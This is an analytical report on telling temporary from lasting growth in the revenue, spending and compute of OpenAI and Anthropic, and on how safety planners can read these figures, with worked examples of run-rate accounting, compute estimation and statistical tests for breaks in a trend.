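# Telling temporary from lasting growth in AI compute, capital and revenue, and when growth calls for a safety response

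## Why growth in AI spending and revenue is read as a warning

Revenue, spending and computing power at the leading AI companies have grown in bursts since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some bursts faded within a year or so, while others led to sustained rapid growth. People who plan for dangerous AI systems want to know which bursts will last, because the money funds later, more capable models. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and especially on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

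These two companies' combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by August. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the AI data research organisation Epoch AI, puts combined growth at 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. The 2026 pace was equivalent to growing 7.5 times in a full year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double their revenue in a year.

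Safety planners include officials who decide when a government institute should hire more model testers and managers who decide when a developer should tighten its security. The $105 billion is of little use to them without some idea of how fast revenue will grow from here. If combined revenue kept multiplying by 7.5 a year, it would reach nearly $800 billion in August 2027. At the pace of 2024 it would reach about $325 billion, and at 1.5 times a year, less than $160 billion. Planners would also want to know what caused the rise, how much of the money will go into computing power for new models, and how many months that leaves to prepare.

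### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies over a stated period. Growth of 200% is a factor of 3, because the increase is added to the original amount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was up 1,206% on a year earlier, a factor of about 13.

A growth factor over another period becomes a yearly factor when raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. The rise from $30 billion to $105 billion is a factor of 3.5 over about seven and a half months, which gives a yearly factor of 3.5 to the power 1.6, or roughly 7.4, close to the published figure. This conversion also magnifies errors, so overstating a quarter's growth factor by 10% makes the yearly factor 46% too high.

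Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. After *m* months, a quantity with yearly factor *g* has multiplied by *g* to the power *m*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *m* gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 2.5 times a year, the result is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. For 3.3 times a year it is 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or about 7 months. Those two doubling times look close, but after three years the faster series has multiplied by 36 and the slower one by less than 16. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled in a little over 7 months at the pace of 2024, in about 5.4 months at that of 2025, and in about 4.1 at that of early and mid-2026.

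Analysts usually draw such series on a logarithmic chart, where equal heights stand for equal ratios: the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Steady growth then makes a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. A trend break, the date at which the growth rate changes, shows up as a bend. (On an ordinary chart, steady doubling always looks as if it has just taken off, wherever the chart happens to end.)

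### What the money and compute figures count

Run rate describes the pace of sales at one moment, while recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. The two differ widely in a company growing this fast. Anthropic's run rate on 30 September 2026 was about $71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its revenue over the twelve months to that date was about $35 billion, according to the prospectus for its public share sale, as cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both figures are correct. Companies also compute run rate differently. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

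Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. A developer that rents computing power may have little capital expenditure, because the cloud company that owns the data centre reports it. The developer instead reports a running cost or a commitment to pay in later years. Anthropic's November filing showed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

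Compute means computing power, and the compute stock is the amount installed at a given time. Analysts often measure the stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training compute is the total number of operations used in a training run. The stock can double without any larger training run if the new chips are used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and running finished models.

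### Three shapes of a surge

Suppose that revenue or compute has doubled every year and now stands at 100, and that it then starts to grow at a rate of fourfold a year. This surge may be a one-off jump in level, as when a new product wins its customers within six months and growth then returns to the old rate from a higher base. The faster growth may also last longer, eighteen months in this example, before the old rate returns, or it may be permanent. The numbers in this table are invented.

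| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surge | 100 | 119 | 141 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| One-off jump in level | 100 | 141 | 200 | 283 | 566 | 1,131 |
| Temporarily higher growth rate | 100 | 141 | 200 | 400 | 1,131 | 2,263 |
| Permanently higher growth rate | 100 | 141 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

For the first two quarters the three surges are identical, so no statistical method could distinguish them from the data alone. After a year the one-off jump has fallen behind, but the eighteen-month surge still matches the permanent one exactly. After three years the permanently faster series is almost three times as large as the one that sped up for eighteen months, and nearly six times as large as the one that jumped. The jump and the eighteen-month surge are both temporary growth because the growth rate falls back, even though the level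 stays higher. Lasting growth is a rate that holds over several product cycles or years.

Whether growth is temporary or lasting matters less when the danger is near, because a temporary surge can bring a nearby threshold forward almost as much as a lasting one. Suppose a worrying capability becomes affordable when the quantity reaches 1,000. The permanently faster series gets there in 20 months, the eighteen-month surge in 22, the jump in 34, and the series with no surge in 40. A planner who correctly predicted that the surge would fade would expect only two more months to prepare than one who thought it would last. If the threshold is 5,000 instead, the figures are 34, 50, 62 and 68 months, and the difference between the two planners grows to 16 months.

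OpenAI's revenue growth rate rose after ChatGPT's launch and then fell back. You and Bye recount that OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $28 million in 2022, reached $1 billion on an annualised basis in 2023, and then tripled in 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) used a statistical comparison to date the slowdown to the end of 2023, and found growth of 3.2 times a year after it. Revenue roughly tripled again, from $13 billion in August 2025 to above $40 billion a year later. Even the slower rate meant that revenue doubled about every seven months, which would be a boom in almost any other industry.

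According to You and Bye, the surge of 2026 may be a temporary acceleration that began when coding agents became good enough to sell widely, or it may be a sign that AI will not mature and slow down as earlier technologies did. They add that long growth curves are often a series of stacked S-curves, each of which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, so the question is how many more are still to come.

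On balance, the autumn figures suggested a slowdown. Anthropic's recognised revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, so its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but its sales then stalled. People familiar with the matter put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Anthropic, meanwhile, added $10 billion to its annualised revenue in October alone, bringing it to $81 billion (The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, 2026). Together, the two companies had about $130 billion in annualised revenue at the end of October, which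 implies growth at a rate of two to three times a year since August.

That is a steep drop from 7.5, but it is based on two or three months of data, figures the companies compute differently, and reports with uncertain dates. Even Anthropic's 47% growth in a disappointing quarter compounds to more than 4.5 times a year, about the combined pace of 2025. thezvi blamed the slowdown mostly on a weak run of models and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

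A recent apparent slowdown also proved misleading. While OpenAI was still larger than Anthropic, Epoch AI observed that Anthropic had been growing 7 times a year since July 2025, down from 10, and might already have started to slow. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue run rate in the first quarter of 2026.

### Why planners treat the figures as safety signals

Growth in AI spending and revenue is read as a warning partly because outsiders can see it. A developer can keep quiet about a training run or an unreleased model, but some of its investors, customers and suppliers talk about its finances. Epoch AI (2025) built a public database of the main developers' revenue, funding, staff, usage and compute spending, with revenue records drawn from company disclosures and press reports. Some developers' finances are easier to see than others'. Anthropic now files accounts with the American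 securities regulator, while most of what is known about OpenAI's sales still comes from unnamed people.

The money also funds later models. Epoch AI found that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total has grown. More compute can produce better models, which bring in more revenue to pay for more compute. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, so investors can fund this cycle for some time even when sales alone would not.

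Some of the figures, especially spending, may move before the public learns of a new capability. About $452 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due before the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit, and much of that will go to models that nobody has trained yet. The $70.7 billion due within a year about equals a year of revenue at the company's September run rate, so its managers are counting on further growth or on investors' cash. Their orders are a forecast by well-informed people with a great deal at stake, but they can still be wrong. Anthropic cautioned in the prospectus that its revenue growth rate "may not be sustainable", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

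Revenue is a poorer early signal because it starts only once a model is on sale, and a system that a developer uses only in-house brings in none. It does show fairly quickly that customers find a released model useful enough to pay for, and You and Bye treat each further quarter of very fast growth as evidence about where AI is heading. They also calculate, in a way they call very naive, that frontier AI revenue would match the present world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. Any company that grows faster than the economy would eventually reach that size on paper, so the calculation is not evidence that AI will. But it does show that this pace can last only for a limited time before either growth slows or the economy goes through an upheaval.

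### False alarms and late responses

A planner who watches these figures can raise a false alarm by mistaking temporary growth for lasting growth. A government might rush through emergency rules, or a developer might halt a project, and then growth drops back. This wastes money, delays products and makes the public less willing to listen the next time. A planner can also respond too late by assuming that lasting growth is temporary until it is proven otherwise. Dangerous models then arrive before the tests, security or laws are ready.

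Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In the invented table, a planner who acts at six months responds to all three surges, and two of those responses are false alarms. A planner who waits until the eighteen-month surge and the permanent one can be clearly told apart must wait about two years, and by then the permanently faster series has reached sixteen times its starting level. Delay matters more when growth is faster. At 2.5 times a year, a quantity grows by about a quarter in the three months until the next quarterly report, but at 7.5 times a year it grows by two thirds.

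Investors face the same two errors, and they act on very little evidence. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main backers, fell by as much as 10% in a day in early December on news that OpenAI was behind its revenue target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. An investor who sold too early can buy the shares back the following week, but a testing institute that stopped hiring on the same news would need many months to find and train the staff it needed if growth resumed.

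## What the published figures measure and where they mislead

Most revenue figures made public between company accounts are run rates. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters Breakingviews how Anthropic calculates its run rate (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies them by 13, then adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. Most of its revenue comes from usage, which brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

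Four weeks of activity determine most of the headline run rate. If one large customer spends an extra $100 million on a single project in those weeks, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, while recognised revenue rises by only $100 million.

Run rates usually come out within days or weeks, often through unnamed sources. Epoch AI warns that both the amounts and the dates in its revenue records may be inaccurate. Date errors matter a lot at these growth rates because, for a company growing tenfold a year, a figure misdated by one month is about 20% too high or too low.

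### Run rate against recognised revenue

Recognised revenue takes longer to become public. Anthropic's second quarter ended on 30 June 2026. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported from documents they had seen that investors had a preliminary figure by mid-August. The accounts became public with the prospectus on 26 October. Third-quarter results came out sooner after the quarter ended, on 2 November. The leaks were accurate. The second-quarter figure leaked as "more than $11.5 billion" and was $11.56 billion in the filing, while the third-quarter figure leaked as $16.8 billion and was later published as $16.96 billion.

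Run rate and recognised revenue can differ widely without either being wrong. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives recognised revenue of $4.73 billion for the same quarter, which is $18.9 billion when annualised by multiplying by four. The run rate at the end of March was therefore almost 60% higher than the quarter's annualised revenue.

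Nearly all of that gap comes from growth within the quarter. Revenue booked over a quarter reflects the average run rate during it, and when growth is exponential that average is

average run rate = (end − start) / ln(end / start)

If the run rate grew at a constant rate from $9 billion to $30 billion, its average over the period was (30 − 9) / ln(30/9), or $17.4 billion a year. This is below the midpoint of $19.5 billion because a quantity growing at a constant rate spends more of the period near its starting level. The recognised figure of $18.9 billion is about 8% higher than this estimate. Rounded run rates, or faster growth in January than in March, could easily explain the difference.

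The same check works a year earlier, for the first quarter of 2025. Anthropic's run rate rose from nearly $1 billion in December 2024 to $2 billion around the end of March 2025, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. The formula gives about $360 million of revenue for the quarter, close to the roughly $376 million the company booked.

A growing company's run rate overstates its sales over the past year and can badly understate its sales over the next. Anthropic's $30 billion run rate in March 2026 would have been a fair forecast of the next year's sales only if sales had stopped growing, but the company booked $28.5 billion in the following six months alone.

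Comparing the two figures can also reveal a change of pace that neither shows clearly alone. Third-quarter revenue annualises to about $68 billion, and the run rate on 30 September was $71 billion, only 5% higher. If growth was smooth, a gap that small means the run rate rose only about 10% over the quarter. The published growth of 47% compares the quarter's average with the previous quarter's, and on this reading most of the climb was over by the end of June. Allowing for a mismatch as large as the first quarter's raises the estimate from 10% to about 30%, which is still well below 47%, so the slowdown was probably sharper than the accounts indicate.

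Anthropic then added $10 billion to its run rate in October, a 14% rise in one month that would amount to nearly fivefold growth if sustained for a year. Run rate shows a change in growth sooner than recognised revenue does, but it is much noisier, so one good month is weak evidence of a new acceleration.

### Anthropic's revenue, quarter by quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16,286 million, 14 times the $1,163 million of a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* adds the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $33.24 billion.

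Quarterly figures show changes of pace more clearly. In the table below, the figures for the first, third and fourth quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtraction, using the half-year and full-year totals and the published growth of 1,206% for the first nine months of 2026.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
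| Q3 2025 | about $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The misleading slowdown of late 2025 also appears in the accounts. Growth fell for two quarters in a row, to 48%, before the fastest half-year in the series. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was almost the same, at 47%, so that figure alone isn't enough to determine whether the surge has ended. Revenue is now eight times as large as it was then, which may make a similar rebound harder.

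These are the best revenue figures available for any specialised frontier developer, but they have weaknesses. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. That is roughly $2 billion over nine months of sales, and stricter enforcement could remove it. The five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue, so a decision by one of them can noticeably change the total. thezvi also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If so, part of any fourth-quarter rebound would be seasonal.

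### Gross and net booking

Businesses can buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic books the full price as revenue and the fee as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking, recording only the share it receives from the cloud company (You and Bye).

Business Standard reports that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47%, went through cloud platforms, and that the platforms kept about $351 million of that, or about 16%. If a customer paid $100 on those terms, Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and $16 of cost under its own method, or $84 of revenue under net booking. Its profit would be the same under both methods.

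Net booking would have cut Anthropic's 2025 revenue by about 8%, and the effect has probably grown since. Cloud platforms brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Some of those fees may have gone to partners other than the cloud companies. Deducting all of them would lower half-year revenue by about 17%, from $16.3 billion to around $13.5 billion, and growth would be 12- or 13-fold instead of 14-fold. Gross booking therefore inflates Anthropic's revenue much more than its growth rate.

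The comparison with OpenAI is harder to correct. Putting its revenue on Anthropic's basis would require knowing how much its cloud partners sell and what share they pass on, and OpenAI doesn't publish accounts that show either. The combined run rate of $105 billion in August adds a gross figure to a net one. This matters little for the growth rate as long as neither company changes its method, but more for claims about which company is larger.

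Accountants choose between the methods by asking who controls the product before the customer gets it. A company that controls it is the principal and books the full price, while one that only arranges the sale is an agent and books its fee. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected regulators and investors to focus on this question. A new contract can turn an agent into a principal. If that happened to a developer that had booked $20 of every $100 its cloud partner charged, its reported revenue from those sales would immediately be five times as high, with no extra customers.

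### Estimating compute from power, bills and chip sales

Frontier developers don't publish counts of the chips they use, so outsiders estimate them from what the developers do disclose. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and servers and an assumed mix of chip generations.

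The estimates imply 2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2023 but only 1.1 in 2025, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Applying the 2023 ratio to OpenAI's 2025 power capacity would give 950,000 H100-equivalents, little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The change in chips also explains why OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year while its power capacity grew about threefold.

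Estimates of computing capacity based on power can be too high, because a data centre may have its electricity connected before all the chips are in place, and because the conversion from power to computing capacity uses peak speeds that chips rarely reach in practice. They can also be too low. OpenAI's total presumably leaves out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add 25%, and at most 50%.

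Cloud spending can be used to check compute estimates based on power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute grew smoothly from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year, it averaged about 900,000, which implies a price of roughly $2 per H100-equivalent hour. Epoch AI used a range of plausible prices and got a compute estimate broadly similar to the one from power. The agreement is encouraging, but the result depends on the assumed price. At $3 an hour, $16 billion would buy an average of only 610,000 H100-equivalents over the year, and at $1.50 it would buy 1.2 million.

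Annual compute spending and year-end power capacity can give different pictures of a company's relative size, because spending covers the whole year and capacity is measured at one point in time. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, around 70% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, about 46% of what OpenAI spent, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have picked up late in the year, which would reconcile the two figures. The capacity figure could also be wrong, since it is OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity.

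A cloud bill can surge because prices rose, even if the buyer uses no more compute. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly a large premium, for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. At $2 an hour each, $15 billion would rent more than 850,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

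Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to the investor-research site Sacra, more than the $8.9 billion it spent in the first half. Even after allowing for a 30% price rise, the amount of computing it bought would be about 70% above the first half's quarterly average. Anthropic's compute use therefore probably grew faster just as growth in its revenue run rate slowed, and a planner who tracked only revenue would have missed the acceleration in compute.

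Chip sales provide an estimate of the world's total AI compute. Nvidia and other suppliers report their revenue every quarter, and analysts convert it into chip counts using estimated prices. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But chips have to be delivered, installed and connected before they can be used. If that takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

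The assumed lag between sale and operation affects everything calculated from the total. OpenAI's 1.7 million units are 8.5% of the chips sold, but 11% of those running if the lag is one quarter and 14% if it is two. The lag also changes over time. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said "within weeks". If the lag across the whole industry fell from two quarters to one, the compute in operation would rise by a third with no extra sales. Sales through server makers can lengthen the lag, since Nvidia may book the revenue before a cloud company has received the chips.

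Sales data are a poor guide to who uses the chips. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Its research arm, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. xAI owns the Colossus 1 data center but Anthropic uses it, so which developer it counts toward depends on whether an analyst sorts compute by owner or by user.

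### The gap in training-compute figures

The compute used to train a particular model says more about its likely abilities than a company's total stock does. It is also the figure that outsiders know least about. In principle the calculation is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A run on 100,000 of them for 100 days, at 40% of peak speed, would use about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If an outsider guessed twice the true number of chips and twice the true length of the run, the estimate would be four times too high, an error about as large as a year's growth on the recent trend.

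On that trend, the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Epoch AI notes that its data on closed models, whose developers don't publish the details, are limited after early 2025. No estimates for the closed models of 2026 are firm enough to extend the trend line. OpenAI's total compute grew at a similar pace up to the end of 2025, which makes a continued rise in training compute plausible but doesn't show how large any one training run was.

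### Plans, commitments, spending and running capacity

The news may report the same dollar of AI investment several times, first as a plan, then as a signed contract, then as spending, and finally as part of a working data centre. Confusing these stages is probably the easiest way to conclude wrongly that there has been a surge.

Company plans are the earliest figures available, but they aren't binding. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. OpenAI also expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, a little slower than before. Such an announcement still sounds like an acceleration because few readers work out the yearly rate.

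Commitments are contracts, many of which require payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity. Their reported totals depend on what the reporter includes. In the autumn of 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had committed $417 billion since the end of 2025, Daily Sabah reported more than $500 billion with six partners, and Financial Express reported $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases. Someone reading these reports in succession might think that the commitments had doubled within a week.

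Even when commitments are counted consistently, their total exaggerates growth in computing, because a contract's full value is added on the day it is signed, though the contract may run for up to 20 years. Leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet begun rose more than sixfold, from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026, while its compute expense in the first half of 2026 was just under four times that of a year earlier. Only about 8% of its latest total commitments falls due in the twelve months to September 2027. The payments due each year are a much better guide to future capacity than the total.

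People also mistake money raised for money spent. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) put Anthropic's share sale at $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement alongside it. When Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November, the banks had exercised their option to buy more shares, which brought the sale to 1.127 billion shares at $83, or $93.5 billion excluding the placement. Not all of that goes to the company, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing holders to sell 23.6 million of the shares, worth about $2 billion at the final price. A company may also hold the money for a long time before spending it. At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised.

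The reported net loss is also a poor measure of spending. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares). The notes became worth more as the company's value rose. The operating loss was $693 million.

Compute expense is closer to what matters because it records the cost of computing in the period. The nearest equivalent for cloud companies is capital expenditure, which comes earlier than the compute it pays for because they buy land, buildings and power equipment before they can switch on any chips.

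Running capacity is the last stage, and the only one at which anyone can train a model. In April 2026 Anthropic signed an expansion with Amazon for several gigawatts, with a target of one gigawatt running by the end of the year. The Business Times reports that Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers lost their financing, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

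### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Lag | Reliability | What can fake a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | Days to weeks | Moderate; methods differ between companies, and dates are often vague | One very busy month, a large one-off customer, a seasonal rebound |
| Recognised revenue | Five weeks to four months after the quarter ends | High for Anthropic, low for OpenAI, which publishes no accounts | A switch from net to gross booking, sales that break the terms of service |
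| Power capacity | Year-end figures, published irregularly | Moderate; depends on the assumed mix of chips | Electricity connected before the chips are installed |
| Cloud bill or compute expense | About five weeks in Anthropic's accounts, irregular elsewhere | High for the dollars, moderate for the computing they buy | Higher prices for the same chips |
| Chip sales | Weeks after the quarter ends, but one or two quarters before the chips run | Good for the world total, poor for any one developer | Stockpiling, sales booked before delivery |
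| Training compute of a model | No firm estimates for closed 2026 models | Low | A wrong guess about the number of chips or the length of the run |
| Announced plans | None; they come months or years before any capacity | Low | Totals that cover many years, repeated announcements of one project |
| Signed commitments | Weeks to months after signing, years before much of the capacity | High for the contract, moderate for delivery | One long contract, a wider definition that adds leases |
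| Money raised | Days | High | A large sale of shares whose proceeds stay in the bank |
| Capital expenditure | Weeks after the quarter ends, but before the capacity runs | High for the dollars, moderate for AI compute | Land and buildings bought early, higher equipment prices |

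## Statistical tests for a change in the growth rate

A trend break appears as a bend on a logarithmic chart, but noise also produces small bends. Analysts therefore test whether a bent line fits so much better than a straight one that the bend is unlikely to be noise. They usually do this with a segmented exponential fit.

### One line or two

The analyst first takes the natural logarithm of each figure, which turns steady growth into a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The analyst then fits a single line by minimizing the residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Next, the analyst fits two lines that meet at a break date, trying every possible date and keeping the one with the lowest RSS.

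Two joined lines can never fit worse than one, since they can always lie end to end. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does so:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of quantities the analyst estimates. The analyst chooses the model with the lower BIC. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second is a penalty that grows with each extra quantity. A single line needs a starting level and a slope, so *k* is 2. Two joined lines also need a second slope and a break date, so *k* is 4. To have the lower BIC, the two joined lines must cut the single line's RSS by 43% when there are 7 points, 34% when there are 12 and 17% when there are 40.

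A single line fitted to the logarithms of Anthropic's recognised revenue over seven quarters, from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, gives growth of 13 times a year and an RSS of 0.115. The best pair of lines meets at the fourth quarter of 2025, with growth of 10 times a year before it and 17 times after, and an RSS of 0.086. This RSS is 25% lower, well short of the required 43%. By this standard, seven points are too few to support even one break, although the quarterly growth rates show a slowdown, a surge and another slowdown. The evidence for the single line is weak, however, because the BIC values differ by only 1.9, which by the usual rule of thumb means odds of about 2.5 to 1 in its favour.

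The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI revenue. First, trying many break dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break, and the penalty for one extra quantity may not fully correct for this. Second, the two lines have to meet, so the model can't represent a one-off jump in level and fits it as a change in slope instead. A steeper second line after a product launch may therefore reflect a jump that is already over.

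### The break in OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's slowdown at the end of 2023 is a much clearer case. Epoch AI fitted both models to records of the company's revenue, and the BIC favoured two lines. Revenue grew by a factor of 13.8 a year from March to December 2023 (90% interval 9.5 to 20) and by a factor of 3.2 a year from then to August 2025 (3.0 to 3.4).

Epoch AI calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, drawing 5,000 new data sets at random from the observed points. Each set repeats some points and omits others, so refitting the growth rate to each one shows how much the estimate depends on particular points. The early interval is wide because its data cover only ten months. Even so, its lower end is almost three times the upper end of the later interval, so a few bad figures could hardly have produced the break.

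A single line fitted to the whole period would have given a growth rate of roughly 5.3 times a year, but OpenAI's revenue didn't grow at that rate in either part. The later rate continued after the data ended, with revenue roughly tripling again over the following year.

The bootstrap cannot correct errors shared by all the records, such as a tendency to leak figures from the best months. A good fit with two lines also doesn't prove that growth changed suddenly. If the rate had fallen gradually over a year, two lines would still have fit better than one, and the analyst would have reported a precise date for a gradual change.

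### How the window changes the answer

The period an analyst chooses can matter as much as the method. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. In January, it had put growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The slowdown came before the January estimate, which averaged the fast growth of 2023 with the slower growth that followed. One year at 6 times and two at 2.5 multiply to 37.5, an average of 3.35 times a year (the cube root of 37.5). The lower October figure is therefore not evidence that growth slowed during 2026.

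This comparison works only if both figures describe the same series. According to the January page's method section, Epoch AI fitted a line to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter, the same kind of series as in October, even though the page refers to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the whole installed stock. The growth rates below come from adding up the quarterly sales in the January data.

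| Suppliers | Period | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | Q2 2022 to Q4 2022 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia only | Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.8 |
| Nvidia and Google | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.8 |
| All suppliers | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.6 |
| All suppliers with data | Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.4 |

So the January data already contained the break. The close match between 3.35 and 3.3 is partly luck, because the January window included most of 2022, when sales barely grew.

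The slowdown is just as clear for Nvidia and Google alone, so a change in data coverage did not create it. Data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in the first quarter of 2024, exactly when the growth rate changes. Epoch AI judged the missing earlier data too small to matter, at less than 10% of production, but in its own table the three companies account for about 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. Adding them raises measured growth at that point and so slightly inflates the long-run figure.

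Nvidia's revenue growth also slowed. Its revenue from computing products was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 3.4 and then 2.6. The slowdown looks milder in dollars, partly because yearly totals smooth out a surge and partly because the H100 provided more computing power per dollar than the chip it replaced.

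The January interval of 2.7 to 4.1 excludes the later rate of 2.5. Epoch AI calculated the interval by assuming that one straight line describes the whole period, so it covers uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the growth rate changed. The quarterly points are also not fully independent, because where only yearly or half-yearly estimates exist, Epoch AI spreads them evenly over the quarters. Huawei's sales, for instance, are identical in all four quarters of 2024. Twelve such points contain less information than twelve independent measurements, and a standard formula that treats them as independent will give too narrow an interval.

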